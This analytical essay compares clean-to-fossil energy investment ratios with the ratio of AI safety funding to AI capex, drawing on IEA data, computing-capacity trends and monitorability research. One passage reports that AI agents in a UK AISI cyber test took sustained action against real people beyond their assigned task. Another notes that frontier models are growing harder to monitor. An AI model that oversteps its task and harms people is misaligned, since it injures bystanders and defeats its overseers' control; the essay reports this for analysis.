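The IEA finds that nearly 90% of annual investment in finding and producing oil and gas since 2019 has offset declines in existing fields rather than increased production. If companies stopped investing, oil production would fall by about 8% a year over the next decade and gas by about 9%. Applied to the IEA's figure of $570 billion for 2025, that share means roughly $510 billion maintained output and about $60 billion increased it.

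This spending still belongs on the driver side, since people would burn less oil if companies let their fields run down. But the amount is a poor guide to how fast the problem is growing. Fields now decline faster than they did in 2010, so companies may have to spend more just to keep output level. The ratio would then fall even though people were burning no more fuel.

Lately, the ratio has more often improved without progress on the problem. The IEA reports that spending on oil and gas production fell by 55% between 2015 and 2026 because of lower costs, quicker projects and more cautious companies. That greatly raised the ratio, but the world's use of oil and gas still rose because companies had found cheaper ways to produce them.

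### Clean energy on top of fossil energy

Clean supply cuts fossil fuel use only if it grows by more than total demand in absolute terms. Suppose a country uses 100 units of energy, 20 clean and 80 fossil, and demand rises by 2 units. If clean supply grows by 0.8 units, fossil use must grow by 1.2 units to meet the rest. Clean supply has then grown by 4% and fossil use by only 1.5%, so the clean share has risen even though the country burns more fossil fuel than before.

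Clean supply covers 40% of new demand in that example, the same share the Energy Transitions Commission finds for the world in 2025. Renewables covered 99% of the growth in electricity, and generation from coal and oil fell. But electricity is only about a fifth of final energy use, and much of the growth in demand came from buildings, heavy industry and long-distance transport that still burn fuel directly.

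Other estimates are higher. The IEA finds that low-emissions sources met nearly 60% of the growth in energy demand, according to Modern Power Systems. The Commission's figure covers only clean electricity, which probably explains some of the difference. The Global Carbon Project puts the contribution of solar, wind and electric vehicles at two thirds. All three estimates are below 100%, which implies that clean energy isn't yet growing fast enough to reduce fossil fuel use.

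The 40% figure also understates how much useful energy clean electricity provides. Evans and Nam explain that about two thirds of the energy in fossil fuels is lost as waste heat, whereas people can use almost all the energy in wind and solar power. If 100 units of new supply include 40 of clean electricity and 60 of fossil fuel, the fossil fuel provides only about 20 units of useful energy. Clean electricity then accounts for two thirds of the growth in useful energy, but burning the fossil fuel still emits the carbon from all 60 units.

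India's ratio has risen without a fall in its emissions. The ratio of clean to fossil investment in its power plants has doubled in five years, to 3 to 1. The Global Carbon Project nevertheless projects that India's emissions will rise by 4.4% in 2026, faster than their average of 3.5% a year over the past decade. Electricity demand is growing by 6.4% a year, which absorbs most of the new clean supply. Some of the 2026 rise may be a rebound from 2025, when mild, wet weather reduced the need for air conditioning.

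The United States now invests more in fossil-fuel power than China does, but the Global Carbon Project expects US emissions to fall by 1.3% in 2026, mainly because coal use jumped in 2025, when gas was expensive and the winter was cold. The IEA estimates that weather accounted for about half of the worldwide rise in emissions from burning fuel in 2025. A single year's rise or fall in emissions is therefore weak evidence about investment.

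### What would have happened without the investment

Emissions might have risen much more without the clean investment, so their rise doesn't show that the investment failed. The IEA estimates that the solar, wind and nuclear power, electric cars and heat pumps added since 2019 avoided about 3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. Solar accounted for 1.5 billion tonnes and wind for 1.1 billion.

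Emissions in 2025 were about 1.8 billion tonnes higher than in 2019. Without these clean energy technologies, they would have been about 4.8 billion tonnes higher, so the technologies prevented a little over 60% of the increase. Such an estimate requires assuming that people would otherwise have burned fossil fuels to get much the same energy. If cheap solar power also encouraged people to use more electricity, clean energy prevented less of the increase.

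Evidence from trade supports the same conclusion. The IEA estimates that five importing regions saved $260 billion on fossil fuels in 2025. China saved the most, around $110 billion. Renewables and efficiency each account for about a third of the total savings, electrification for a fifth, and nuclear power for the rest.

This is good evidence that clean energy replaced fuel in those regions, but weaker evidence of progress on climate change. The amount a country saves by not importing a tanker of oil depends on the oil's price, not its carbon content. When China imports less, the world price also falls a little, and someone elsewhere may burn some of the oil that China didn't buy. A rising ratio seems to be a fair sign that people are burning less fossil fuel than they otherwise would, but a poor sign that they are burning less than last year.

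### From AI capex to capability

In AI, driver spending quickly buys computing power, which researchers can measure. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The four big technology companies' capex grew only about 1.7-fold a year from 2024 to 2026, so a dollar of capex now seems to buy considerably more computing power than before, much as a dollar of solar investment buys more panels.

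Raw computing power still understates the change. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that the amount of work the world's chips could do running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power.

Whether AI safety is gaining ground depends on the measure used. The table shows the growth in philanthropic safety funding from 2025 to 2026 divided by the growth in each of three measures of the driver. The periods don't match exactly, so the results are rough.

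| Measure of the driver | Growth in a year | Change in the ratio, funding as listed (up 3.3-fold) | Change in the ratio, cautious count (up 2.2-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-company capex | 1.7-fold | Up about 90% | Up about 25% |
| Computing power | 2.6-fold | Up about 25% | Down about 15% |
| Capacity to run agents | 4.6-fold | Down about 30% | Down about 50% |

The bottom row is probably the most relevant for monitoring, which gets more expensive as more agents run. But safety researchers can use the same cheaper AI in their own work, so their money goes further too.

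More computing has come with more capable models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. But the link between capex and capability is much looser for individual companies. Anthropic, which makes Claude, rents much of its computing power and will spend about $30 billion on computing in 2026. Meta doesn't hold the record, even though its capex is nearly five times as large.

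Capability also spreads without much new spending. Stewart (2026), in the October edition of *The Epoch Brief*, says the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. A month later, Bogaart and colleagues reported that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, had built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A freeze on capex would slow the arrival of stronger models, but it wouldn't stop people from using existing capabilities more cheaply.

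Some capex buys little new capability. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla 2026) finds that demand for tokens, the chunks of text that models process, seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Companies therefore have a strong reason to use new chips to serve customers rather than for research. Other chips can't be used yet because they lack electricity. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes shortages of gas turbines and transformers and delays in connecting data centres to the grid. Money spent on a data centre that has no power yet counts as capex, even though it hasn't improved the company's models.

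### Whether safety results follow safety money

AI safety has no unit of measurement like a tonne of carbon dioxide, so anyone assessing progress has to use test scores, incidents and expert judgement. Some test scores improved in 2026, including those of the small open models that Chen and colleagues' AI agents retrained. But in December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a study for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), that many of the properties that let people oversee frontier models are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

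These findings are compatible, because researchers can train a model to do better on a behaviour they know how to test even as newer models become harder to monitor in general. The second trend is more worrying for anyone who mainly fears loss of control, because people need oversight most when a model does something nobody thought to test for.

Money may also be slow to produce results. Many of the large grants of 2026 went to groups that will spend them over several years, and a new method helps only once a lab has adopted it. Safety knowledge accumulates over time, as solar capacity does, and one year's grants add only a little to it. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that capability progress has outpaced several risk management practices, which could happen even if every safety dollar were well spent.

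Incidents are closer to real harm than test scores are, but they are hard to interpret. In August, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people during one of its cyber tests, going well beyond their assigned task. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several such incidents across the sector. The institute paused its riskiest tests, restricted the agents' internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By October it could resume most of the paused tests.

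The agents in that incident had internet access because the institute wanted a realistic test of how dangerous they were. Safety spending helped to cause the incident, and also paid for discovering and reporting it. If nobody paid for testing, we would know of fewer incidents but be in more danger. If reported incidents rise along with safety budgets, we can't tell from the count alone whether the spending is ineffective or people are looking harder.

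Comparing companies might help show whether the ratio tracks progress, if some devoted a much larger share of their resources to safety than others and had better results. Nobody has published the figures needed for this. Anthropic's rough estimate of 6% covers a single week, and OpenAI hasn't published accounts that would show whether it met its 20% pledge. No existing comparison of companies can show whether a larger share for safety causes better results or is only correlated with them.

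Full accounts wouldn't entirely solve this. There are only about five leading labs, and they differ in their models, customers and willingness to report bad news. A company with cautious managers might spend more on safety and also release its models more slowly, so its good record could be due to the slower releases. Spending may also rise in response to danger, because a lab that has just had a frightening result has good reason to expand its safety team.

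A phased rule would provide better evidence than anything available now. If a government required some companies to raise the share of their spending that goes to safety a year before others, researchers could compare how the two groups' models changed on the same independent tests. The companies could not be allowed to choose their group, and the result would still be uncertain because there are so few of them.

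### Data centres on both sides

Data centres connect the two ratios directly, because AI capex creates demand for electricity, which takes investment to supply. The IEA estimates that supplying data centres required over $100 billion of energy investment in 2025, more than the total for Africa's energy sector. According to Evans and Nam, data centres accounted for 15% of the growth in the world's electricity use that year, though they still use only about 2% of the total.

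Part of the money goes to fossil fuels. Orders for gas-fired power plants reached 130 gigawatts in 2025, and American data centres were a major factor, though not the only one. Based on figures in the Energy Transitions Commission's report, companies committed about $168 billion to new gas plants in the five quarters to March 2026. Of this, $27 billion (16%) went to plants built solely for American data centres, and another $61 billion went to grid-connected American plants, which will supply both data centres and other customers.

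If all 130 gigawatts ran half the time and emitted a typical 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, they would produce about 230 million tonnes a year. That is 0.6% of the world's fossil emissions, but slightly more than the 210 million tonnes that the IEA says new nuclear plants avoided in 2025. Gas plants also last for decades. The net increase would be smaller if some of the new plants replaced coal.

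Technology companies are also among the biggest customers for clean power. They signed around 40% of all corporate contracts to buy renewable electricity in 2025, according to the IEA. Their conditional agreements with developers of small nuclear reactors grew from 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 45 gigawatts. LSE's *Has the clean energy transition stalled* argues that AI will probably speed up the move to renewables in the long run, although data centres still get about 56% of their energy from fossil fuels.

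Much of this, on both sides, is still only planned. A conditional agreement may not lead to a reactor, and the IEA's satellite tracking shows that many of the gas projects at data centres are at an early stage. A contract for solar power may also pay for a solar farm that somebody would have built anyway. And if the data centre uses as much electricity as the solar farm produces, the contract has kept emissions from rising without reducing them. The University of Sussex's *Energy-hungry AI and air conditioning risk wiping out climate gains* describes a study that makes a similar point about the whole power sector. Wind and solar outpaced growth in electricity demand in the first three quarters of 2025, but the researchers warn that data centres and air conditioning could reverse this.

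A new data centre can improve the energy ratio while increasing emissions. Suppose a company builds one that needs a new $300 million gas plant and $600 million of power lines and transformers. The IEA would count the plant as fossil investment and the lines and transformers as clean. That is a clean-to-fossil ratio of 2 to 1, above the world's 1.8 to 1, so the project would slightly raise the world's ratio. The data centre itself would count as AI capex and make the AI ratio slightly worse.
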